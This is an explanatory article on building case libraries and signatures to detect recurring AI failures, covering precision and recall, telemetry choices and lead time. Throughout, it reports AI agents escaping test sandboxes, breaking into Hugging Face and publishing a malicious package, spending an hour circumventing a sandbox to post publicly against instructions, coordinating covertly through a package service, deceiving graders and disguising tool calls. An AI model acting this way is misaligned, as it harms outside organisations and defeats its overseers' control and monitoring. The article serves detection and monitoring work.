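# Matching past AI failures to live system data for early warning

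## What incident matching is

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source machine learning models. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

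Incident matching means comparing records of past failures with a system in use, to warn that a known kind of failure may be happening again. Anthropic's search is one form of it. A case library is the collection of past failures, and each entry, called a case record, describes a failure in enough detail for someone to compare it with another system. A library may hold a single case, as Anthropic's in effect did that week, or thousands. Researchers often start from one of two public collections, the AI Incident Database, run by a small non-profit, or the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

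Incident collections differ on whether an event must have caused harm to be included. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in force. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, while the OECD's definition of an AI incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident both require that harm has occurred. This difference matters for early warning because a library built on the narrower definitions leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses include cases in which somebody caught the failure in time, and those cases show how such failures can be caught.

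In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but in fact it did. The model came across setup instructions for a Python package that did not exist, and set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To do this it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. After failing to get a phone number, the model found a free email provider that worked, opened the account and uploaded the package, which stayed public for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

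That session is a run, and the record of it is the transcript. Transcripts are part of a system's telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself, which also includes metrics, logs and tool calls. A precursor is a signal that tends to come before harm. In this run, the attempts to get a phone number and open accounts came before any outsider was harmed. One run cannot establish that tendency, but it can suggest where to look. A signature is a pattern that an engineer takes from a past failure and can test against telemetry. Here it might be "a run in a supposedly sealed environment gets an answer from a public web address". Lead time is the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of. An alarm on the first outside connection would have left Anthropic all the time the model spent trying to get a phone number, while an alarm on the upload would have left less than an hour.

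### Three comparisons

Before a system has produced any telemetry, a company can compare its purpose and setting with past incidents to see what has gone wrong with similar products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a research system that does this. It takes a description of a new or hypothetical product, uses a language model to sort the product into categories such as application domain and target user group, and by default returns the five incidents with the highest relevance scores from a collection of 2,034. The results can be available months before launch and need not change often; the RiskLens pipeline takes in new products and incidents once a month. But a match warns only of a possibility. If a hiring tool resembles earlier ones that discriminated, that resemblance is there from the day a firm installs it and remains whether or not the tool is discriminating.

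Comparing live behaviour with past failures answers the narrower question of whether a known failure is starting now. The answer is most useful before harm occurs, and how quickly it must come depends on what the system can do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* covers agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools, and distinguishes their reversible actions from their irreversible ones. Payments, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible. A check on a payment has to finish before the payment goes through, so it has seconds at most, whereas a daily check may be enough to catch a slow decline in answer quality. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar range of speeds in the checks AI providers already run: filters that screen inputs and outputs as the model works, heavier classifiers that re-examine flagged exchanges after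 a delay, and periodic reviews of pooled logs.

In a retrospective search, an organisation looks through its stored telemetry for unnoticed earlier cases of a newly discovered kind of failure. The time this takes depends on the volume of records and on whether anyone knows which ones are relevant. Anthropic found its three incidents the day after it began looking, but it found a fourth, from January, only in August, in a set of transcripts that it says its first search had missed. A retrospective search comes too late to prevent the harm it finds, but the organisation can still stop a failure that is continuing and alert the people affected, who may not know about it. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected the activity.

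### Signatures and anomaly detection

Strictly speaking, incident matching means testing telemetry against signatures of known failures. Anomaly detection flags departures from the system's normal behaviour, without reference to any known failure. Most organisations that monitor AI systems will want some of each.

Each signature match points to a past case, so the person who receives the alert can look up what happened last time, how bad it became and what stopped it. But a signature finds only failures that are already in the library, and only in the forms its author allowed for. A narrow signature can therefore miss similar failures. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, while the Claude models went through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. A signature for OpenAI's particular exploit would have found none of Anthropic's three incidents. Anthropic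 found them by looking for a broader sign, internet access from environments that should have had none. Broader signatures also flag more harmless runs, so the broadest signature isn't always the best.

Anomaly detection can find a failure that nobody has recorded before. Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, and a co-author argue in Tech Policy Press that constraints on agents depend on predicting failures, and that monitoring is for the failures nobody can predict. In The Next Web's *AI agent reliability requires a new model of observability*, Robert Hommes, founder of the company Moyai, argues that conventional monitoring tools look for known failure patterns such as HTTP error codes, so they can record a success when an agent finishes its task with the wrong outcome. He wants engineers to find what is different first and then determine whether it is wrong,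 instead of writing another rule after each new failure. This is a founder's argument rather than a trial result, but the problem he describes is real.

His second step takes most of the work, because a new customer, a public holiday or a model update will all make telemetry look different without being a failure. Anomaly detection can also miss a failure that is part of the system's normal behaviour. If a hiring model has disadvantaged the same group of applicants since its first day, its record is steady, and an anomaly detector trained on that record has nothing to flag. A signature from an earlier hiring case, such as a gap in selection rates between groups, could find the failure if the telemetry includes the groups. So neither method makes the other redundant. An anomaly that turns out to be a failure can also be added to the library as a new case record and supply a new signature.

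### Four measures of a detector

Suppose an organisation tests one signature on 10,000 runs, and reviewers have established the truth about every run. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real failures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs in which the failure occurs, here 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Recall is the share of real failures that the signature flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures, 40 out of 239, or about 17%.

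Readers easily confuse the last two. A false-alarm rate of 2% means that 2% of harmless runs trigger an alarm, but in this example five out of six alarms are false. This happens because failures have a low base rate. Harmless runs outnumber them by 199 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of harmless runs produces more false alarms than true ones. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, a rarer failure would give an even lower precision.

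Precision is fairly easy to measure, since someone can review the flags. Recall is much harder, because it requires a count of the failures that the signature did not flag, and nobody has that count for a real system. A partial measurement is available for generative AI cloud services. In a 2025 analysis cited by Sidhu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found that people reported 38.3% of production incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. If the monitors missed every incident that people reported, their recall was about 62% at best, since this calculation leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. The figure may not apply to other failures, such as agents misusing their tools.

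Recall also describes one detector and one kind of failure. A signature for leaked passwords may catch every leaked password but detect no biased hiring decisions. Coverage is a broader measure, the share of important failures that the library and the telemetry together could reveal.

### Why a list of vulnerabilities is a poor model

Software security has had a matching system for decades, and it is an obvious one to consider copying for AI. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier. A company compares the list with an inventory of the software it runs and installs the fix wherever it finds a listed version.

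*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) argues that this works because a flaw in code is a discrete thing that exists "at rest", whether or not anyone ever exploits it. Many AI failures instead occur when someone puts a system to a use it cannot handle reliably, even though the system is working as designed. A hiring model trained on biased historical data reproduces the bias because its designers trained it to reproduce patterns in the data. A language model that fabricates a citation has likewise met its design objective, which is to produce plausible text. The same language model may do no damage when a novelist uses it and a great deal when a law firm does.

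This makes looking up incidents by model or vendor name unreliable. Kornilova and colleagues point out that a widely used model accumulates incidents from many applications unrelated to the one being assessed, and that the most instructive past incident may involve a different model. Finding no match is also less reassuring than a clean scan for software flaws. Incident databases lean towards events that drew media or academic attention, so the lack of a match is not evidence that the risk is absent.

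Kornilova and colleagues rightly confine their argument to non-security incidents. Vulnerability lists already exist to record flaws like the one OpenAI's models exploited, once someone has discovered them. Anthropic's incidents fall between the security and non-security categories. The open internet connection was a fault that existed before any model ran, and a check of the network paths could have found it then. But the attacks also needed a model that had been told to break into targets and falsely assured that none of them were real, a combination that has no natural entry in a vulnerability list.

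### What is in use and what is proposed

Retrospective search is in use, at least at Anthropic, and comparison by purpose and setting is in use on a modest scale. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method from Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the AI Incident Database. Kornilova directs machine learning at Trustible and McGregor founded the database, so their paper is an insider account of a working method, not an independent test. RiskLens is a research prototype with a user study of 21 people.

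The position on live comparison is less clear. Automated monitoring of deployed models exists, but the classifiers that Sidhu and colleagues describe check output for forbidden categories of harmful or policy-violating content. They do not compare behaviour with the traces of particular past failures. The Partnership on AI's proposal, published on 11 September 2025, is not quite incident matching either, because it does not require a case library. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour, flags anomalies, and then halts the agent or refers the matter to a person. The Partnership acknowledges that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agents, and calls for further technical research and regulatory guidance. In a separate report, it found that the software frameworks on which companies build agents do not consistently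 generate the records that monitoring needs.

The broadest account of current practice is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, and concludes that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are "nascent". Participants reported a lack of trusted standards. One asked how companies could share incidents across the industry, and another said it was unclear what an organisation should do after a monitor flags an anomaly. The report also lists telemetry as underused, but the remark behind that entry was about what telemetry shows about patterns of use, not failures.

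These are practitioners' opinions rather than an audit of what companies run, and the workshops took place in April and May 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that they cover incident monitoring only briefly. Still, Sidhu and colleagues, writing a year later, similarly conclude that there are no standard monitoring requirements. They add that near-miss surveillance is a formal part of detection in mature high-risk industries but has no widely adopted equivalent in AI. For now, an organisation that wants near misses in its case library will have to collect most of them itself.

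## Building a library of past failures

Published cases are the easiest to collect, but they usually include the least technical detail. An organisation will have far more detail on its own failures, though fewer of them, so most libraries will need both kinds of case.

### Where cases come from

By the end of July 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1618. Anyone can submit a report, and the editors also search for cases themselves. Atherton (2026) reviews the latest 148 entries in *AI Incident Roundup*. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through the local press and added a group of older cases that had received little attention abroad. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. He puts 27 of the 148 entries under scams and impersonation, and 11 under agents, cybersecurity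 and operational misuse. A company that wants to monitor its own agents can therefore expect to set most new entries aside.

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident 1604*, is typical of the database. It has a short description, dated notes from the editor, the organisations allegedly responsible and harmed, the AI systems involved, and 12 reports from news outlets, companies and researchers. It has no fields for logs, prompts, tool permissions or system settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found the same gap across the public databases, which depend on news stories and voluntary submissions. The AI Incident Database also hosts several sets of labels for harms and technical causes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that none of them covers every incident, so a search by label will miss the unlabelled ones.

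AIAAIC also takes public submissions and reviews them by hand. It accepts events that could have caused harm, but only once they are public. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the two collections and found 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They could identify who was harmed and how, but they could not examine any system's components because they had only public information. When an account left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. That rule is defensible for a study of risks, but a library that imported their labels would contain unconfirmed harms.

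The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger, with about 18,500 entries, because software collects them from news articles and classifies them. It also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The software gave that label to an article about how people might misuse AI for espionage and cyberattacks. No system had failed, so an engineer could not take a signature from the entry. The monitor can show which kinds of failure are in the news, but someone has to read the entries before adding any to a library.

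Regulators can demand details that companies would not volunteer, but so far they do so only for serious events. The EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template collects the start, end and detection dates, the product's identifiers and software versions, and a first guess at the cause. These details would identify the system more precisely than most news stories do. But McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such reports at scale does not yet exist, so companies cannot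 yet use them as a source of cases.

Mandatory reporting may also discourage candour, because people are reluctant to describe their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a confidential reporting system alongside the regulator's own. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that few serve both learning and accountability.

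The remaining source is an organisation's own records, including its post-mortems (written reviews of failures). Normally, only these records can include telemetry. They can also include near misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one in which a model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out and never ran. The people running an outside database would have had no way to learn of it.

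McGregor points out that a company may have to hand over a candid account of harm to the other side in a lawsuit, which gives it a reason not to write one. Many firms instead keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He suggests that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements. This seems workable, and a library can draw on complaints and bug reports as long as somebody promptly links each one to the logs. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so a team that took six weeks to notice a near miss under a similar policy could find the logs gone.

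### What a case record needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors are development choices that stay the same wherever the agent runs, such as its training data or its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one deployment and include the task, the available tools and the material the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handles its inputs, such as overlooking an instruction or choosing a bad course of action. The term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. One incident often has causes of all three kinds.

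To investigate these causes, Ezell and colleagues want activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. They would put the exact model and system version in every incident report, and have companies keep fuller records, such as complete logs and the state of each tool before and after use, for investigators who ask. An organisation building its own library can keep all of this together. For comparison with telemetry, each case record needs nine fields:

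- **Purpose:** what the system was for and what task it had.
- **Setting:** the model version, tools and permissions, and who or what the system could affect.
- **Enabling conditions:** what had to be true for the failure to happen.
- **Ordered events:** what happened in what sequence, with times, because lead time depends on the intervals.
- **First observable sign:** the earliest event that left a trace in the telemetry, which may come well after the failure began.
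- **Safeguards present:** which protections were in place, and which of them worked.
- **Harm:** what damage occurred, or would have occurred in a near miss.
- **Cause:** the best available explanation.
- **Confidence in the cause:** how strong the evidence for that explanation is.

Public accounts often support more than one explanation, so confidence has its own field. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public record whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Developers can also be unsure of the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have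 caused the problem in combination.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which people mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The same three labels would work for every field in a case record.

### A worked example

On 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described a less serious failure. An internal model designed for long autonomous work was attempting the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark where entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model.

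OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions for entrants, which are to open a pull request (a proposed change to a code repository) on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have prevented the upload, but the model spent an hour getting past the restrictions and then opened pull request 287. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting submissions cite it.

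The case record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Improve on the best result in a public machine learning benchmark |
| Setting | Internal evaluation of a long-running model in a sandbox, with instructions to post to Slack; exact model version and full tool list unknown |
| Enabling conditions | Two conflicting instructions about where to post; a weakness in the sandbox; enough time to keep trying |
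| Ordered events | Model finds the method; tries for an hour to get past the restrictions; opens a public pull request; OpenAI closes it; other entrants reuse the method |
| First observable sign | Repeated attempts to reach an outside service (estimated) |
| Safeguards present | The Slack-only instruction and the sandbox, which both failed; monitoring of internal use, whose part in the discovery is unknown |
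| Harm | An internal result became public and OpenAI could not take it back; no other harm reported |
| Cause | The model acted on the benchmark's posting instructions instead of OpenAI's |
| Confidence in the cause | Known as a description of the behaviour; the reason for it is unknown |

The last row affects what an engineer should look for. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It does not say that forgetting caused this failure. The model may have lost track of the Slack instruction, or it may have remembered both instructions and given the benchmark's more weight. If it forgot, the risk should grow with the length of the run, but if it weighed the two and chose wrongly, a short run with conflicting instructions could fail the same way. The model's written reasoning might show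 which happened, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. Until somebody checks, the record should list both possibilities.

An engineer can separate what could recur from what was accidental by changing one detail at a time and asking whether the failure could still have happened. It could have happened with a different benchmark, public site or discovery, so those details are accidental, as are Slack and the pull request number. But if the benchmark had also told entrants to post to Slack, the model would have had no obvious reason to go to GitHub, so the conflict between instructions is part of what could recur.

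Persistence belongs there too, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI reports that its earlier models gave up on the pull request when they could not get past the sandbox. The particular weakness in the sandbox is incidental, since OpenAI can repair it, but another sandbox may well have a different one. The hour the model needed describes one model in one environment. A more capable model might need only minutes, so nobody should assume an hour of lead time elsewhere.

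### How broad a signature should be

An engineer could draw at least three signatures from this record. The narrowest would flag a pull request to the NanoGPT speedrun repository from a test environment. The broadest would flag any run that posts to an outside service. A signature between these two would flag runs that try to reach an outside service, are blocked, and later post to a destination the task does not permit.

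Suppose an organisation's agents complete 20,000 runs a month (all figures here are invented). The agent posts something externally with permission in 6,000 of these runs and against instructions in five, one of which involves the NanoGPT repository.

| Signature | Runs flagged | Real failures flagged | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pull request to the NanoGPT repository | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
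| Forbidden destination after a block | 40 | 4 | 80% | 10% |
| Any post to an outside service | 6,005 | 5 | 100% | 0.08% |

The narrow signature never raises a false alarm, but it would miss the same model making the same mistake on any other site. The broad signature finds every failure, but each one is mixed in with about 1,200 permitted posts. Most organisations would choose the middle signature. Its 36 false alarms might be cases where a user gave permission but the destination was never added to the permitted list.

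Even so, the middle signature misses one failure, which occurred in a run where nothing blocked the agent. This gap is realistic, because when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the internet connection was already open, and a signature that requires a block would not have matched. The engineer could drop that condition and accept more false alarms, or write a second signature for open connections. Both options require a record of which destinations each task permits. Without that record, the engineer can write only the narrowest and broadest signatures.

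Categories can also be too broad. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar injuries, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A database could reasonably label both as collisions with the same technical cause, but a signature for one would not match the other. Someone building a library should split such a category before drawing signatures from it.

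### Harmless look-alikes

A library that contains only failures cannot show whether a signature is too broad. In the invented example, the broadest signature catches all five failures, and the engineer sees the problem only after running it on the 6,000 permitted posts. The library therefore also needs harmless look-alikes, which are runs whose telemetry resembles that of a past failure but in which the AI did nothing wrong.

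The best look-alikes differ from the failure in one important way. For the public-repository case, one example is an agent that opens a pull request because its user asked for one. Another is an agent that meets a block, retries a few times because it mistakes the block for a network fault, and then reports the problem to its user. If a signature flags the second agent as readily as the original failure, it is mostly detecting retries.

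OpenAI's account includes a possible look-alike. One of the six later submissions, pull request 300, came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 while Prime Intellect was evaluating it on the same benchmark. The two events could look much alike in a log, because in both a model under evaluation opened a pull request in the same public repository. OpenAI does not say whether Prime Intellect had authorised the post. If it had, only that permission would distinguish the post from a failure, so the library would need to record permissions. Until someone confirms the permission, the case should stay out of the harmless set.

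OpenAI's earlier models are harder to classify. They apparently faced the same conflict and gave up, so no harm followed. But they may have tried to post publicly first, which would make their runs near misses. A reviewer would need the transcripts to decide. Labeling these runs harmless without checking could train a detector to ignore the start of the failure.

Dismissed alerts are a better source of look-alikes than public databases, whose editors do not collect events in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI now has a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Each run that a user allows to continue is a candidate look-alike, but users can be wrong, so a second reviewer should check a sample.

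OpenAI also used past failures to test its new safeguards. It replayed a small set of environments where the model had misbehaved and found that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity, but it did not publish the rates. Replaying failures also does not measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A standing set of look-alikes would let a team measure whether those interruptions fall after each change.

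### Duplicates and variants

A library should combine several accounts of one event into one case record. The AI Incident Database attaches 12 reports to Incident 1604, for example, and the OECD's monitor also groups articles about the same event. If a library holds two copies of a case, an engineer may derive a signature from one copy and test it on the other. The test will succeed without showing whether the signature can detect a new failure.

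Whether to count repeated failures as one incident or many is an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The AI Incident Database treats an incident as a variant of a known case if it has the same causes, harms and AI system, and groups it under the first report. Its editors have also used a single entry for 53 reported instances of OpenAI agents posting ChatGPT users' images to external hosts.

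This is sensible for a public archive, but matching needs a different arrangement. The rule that variants must share an AI system would separate the public-repository case from the same failure in another company's model, which is the kind of recurrence that incident matching is meant to catch. A library can instead group cases by mechanism, such as "agent posts to a public destination against instructions", whatever the model. It should still keep a separate record for each occurrence. If 53 posts all followed the same early sign, they are much better evidence of a precursor than one post, but an engineer can see this only if the library keeps all 53 sequences. When dividing cases between building and testing, the engineer should also keep closely related occurrences together, for the same reason as with duplicates.

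### Revising and retiring cases

First accounts are often incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in five days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, and outside researchers published a technical reconstruction only on 25 September. The editor's notes on Incident 1604 now record that the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack, which an engineer could test for. A company that copied the entry in July and never returned to it could have missed this. Each case record therefore needs the date of its last review and a link to its sources. If the cause or the first observable sign changes, someone should recheck the signatures drawn from the record.

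Changes to the monitored system are another reason to review records. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers log changes to training data, learning methods and scaffolding with each new version. A library's owner can use the same log to decide which records to reopen. A new tool may create the conditions for an old failure, and a new log format may stop a signature from working without producing any error. Labels also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of technology-based categories designed before transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in such a set.

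A signature may stop being useful before its case does. Once OpenAI has repaired the weakness in its sandbox, a signature for that exact weakness has little further use there, but conflicting instructions and a persistent model can still cause the same failure by another route. The case should therefore stay in live matching until the conditions that enabled it can no longer occur, for instance because the company has withdrawn the tool involved. Even then, it is worth archiving because the tool may return.

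A signature that has flagged nothing for a year may have stopped working, or the failure may be rare, so the lack of flags alone is a poor reason to retire it. To find out which, a team can recreate the original conditions in a test environment and see whether the signature fires. The team should try several times, because OpenAI found that a model does not always repeat an unwanted action in a replay.

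## Which live signals to record

A signature works only if the telemetry contains the events it describes. The public-repository case, for example, requires a record of permitted destinations. But an organisation must choose what to record before it knows which failure it will look for. It cannot sensibly keep everything, because full records take a lot of work to review and often contain private information.

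The table compares eight kinds of signal. The ratings are rough judgements and will vary between systems.

| Signal | Failures it can reveal | How early | Storage | Privacy cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and outputs | Harmful or false answers; instructions hidden in a document | When the input arrives, or with the output | Medium | High: users' own words |
| Written reasoning | Plans to break a rule; a forgotten or misread instruction | Often before the action | High for long runs | High: it repeats the input |
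| Tool calls | Forbidden actions; repeated attempts after a block | Just before or during the action | Medium | Medium to high: may include personal data and passwords |
| Network and credential use | Escape from a test environment; theft of data; hidden contact between agents | At the first attempt | Medium | Low in tests, higher when the agent works for a user |
| Infrastructure load | Runaway loops; activity by many agents at once | Usually late | Very low | Almost none |
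| Safety-classifier scores | Content in categories the classifier covers | Seconds after the text | Very low | Low if the text is discarded |
| Shifts in data | Slow decline; use on cases the system was not built for | Days to months before the harm is visible | Low | High if it requires data on sensitive characteristics |
| User complaints | Harm that nobody thought to monitor | After the first harm | Very low | Medium: personal accounts |

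Storage is rarely the main expense. If an organisation's agents complete 20,000 runs a month and each transcript takes up 2 megabytes (both figures are invented), the transcripts need 40 gigabytes a month, which is cheap. Reading them can cost far more. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the Hugging Face attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimate that they used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model credits, some of it on experiments. AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators found that they were often unreliable.

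The privacy risk is harder to reduce. An organisation can delete the full text after a few weeks and keep only counts, scores and identifiers, but it then can't search that text for kinds of failure it discovers later.

### Signals from the agent

Written reasoning can give the earliest warning because a model may write out a plan before acting on it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders. The company already monitored written reasoning at the time, but mainly for internal use of coding agents, not for research runs like these.

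Tool calls are better evidence of what an agent did, as long as the record is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had disguised a tool call in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that it appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases they saw were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, an organisation should keep a second record of important actions where the agent cannot change it.

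Safety-classifier scores take up little space, but a high score shows only that the content looks dangerous, not whether the agent had permission. OpenAI had turned off its production classifiers for the tests that led to the attack because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says the classifiers would have flagged the output as unsafe. They would probably have flagged honest attempts too, since the task was to write working exploits. Hugging Face had the same problem while investigating the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial AI services blocked its staff from analysing the attack logs because the services' guardrails could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

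### Signals from the surroundings

Network and credential records are especially useful for monitoring agents, because an agent usually has to connect to something or log in before it can harm an outsider. Elastic recommends watching for outcomes such as access to stored credentials and connections to unusual destinations, instead of trusting everything an approved AI tool does. Elastic sells security software, but its advice fits this case, where the agents reached the internet through an approved package service.

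Load is the easiest signal to record, but it tends to rise late. In the Hugging Face attack, the rate of messages between agents peaked on 11 July, the day the agents broke in. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, also shows a spike in activity that day. An alarm triggered by that peak would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

A data shift is a change in the cases a system receives. Suppose 5% of the applicants in a lender's training data were self-employed, and after an advertising campaign 30% of new applicants are. The lender can see this within days from simple counts, whereas it may take months to discover unpaid loans or wrongly refused applicants. But the model may handle self-employed applicants well, so the shift is only a reason to check. If the lender wants to know whether the model treats ethnic groups equally,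 it needs data on ethnicity, which is more intrusive to collect.

Complaints usually come after someone has been harmed, but they can still arrive in time to protect the next person. They are most useful for detecting failures that produce no technical error, such as a confident but wrong answer about a refund.

### A common format for the records

These signals are much easier to compare across systems that use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a standard format for metrics, logs and traces. A trace is a set of timed records of the steps in one piece of work, so it can represent a run. The project's conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the model requested, the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the tool an agent called.

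In late 2025 OpenTelemetry still classed these conventions as in development, so names could change between versions. A team should check their current status and record the version it uses, because a renamed field can silently disable a signature. The conventions also recommended that software not capture prompts and outputs by default, since they can be large and sensitive. A company that keeps a monitoring tool's default settings may therefore have the timing of every model call after a failure, but not the prompts or outputs. A team can choose to capture them in the trace, or store them separately under stricter access rules and put only a reference in the trace. It would also have to add its own field for which actions a task permits.

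### How to measure lead time

To measure lead time, an organisation has to decide what counts as the time of the warning and the time of the harm. The warning should count from when it reaches somebody who can act on it, because nobody can respond to a log entry they haven't read. The definition of the harm should not change after the event.

A warning is useful only if the lead time is longer than the time people need to investigate and stop the system. OpenAI's report has enough detail to calculate the lead time for one episode, on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related activity. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents stole the credentials they used to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43 UTC, so the lead time for that harm was 2 hours and 40 minutes. Responders began stopping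 the runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert and almost three hours too late to prevent the theft.

The definition of harm also determines which signals count as precursors. A blocked connection can come before any damage, while the use of a stolen password at another company usually means the damage has begun. But if the harm is defined as the theft of customer data, the same password use may still be an early sign.

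### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents in this incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. They were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent in a training run used Artifactory to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, using the service as a message board.

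The table measures lead time to 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face production server first returned internal data to an agent. The times and interpretations come from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

| Date (UTC) | Signal | Who saw it | What they took it to mean | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board; forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | Not stated | About 45 days |
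| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep, in which a program probes a network for open services | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network; no need to stop the run | About 14 days |
| Late 4 July, with an alert on 5 July | Artifactory failed under heavy agent traffic | OpenAI's incident responders | Somebody had gained administrator access to Artifactory | About 6 days from the outage, 5 from the opening of a security incident |
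| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 and started a new message board by 16:01 | Nobody at OpenAI, as far as its report shows | No interpretation at the time | Just over 3 days, all unused |
| 11–13 July | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, probably on 13 July or later | An attack by an unknown operator's autonomous agents | None |
| 19 July | Alert about unusual identity-related activity | OpenAI's responders | A problem inside OpenAI, with no known link to Hugging Face | None: 8 days after the breach |

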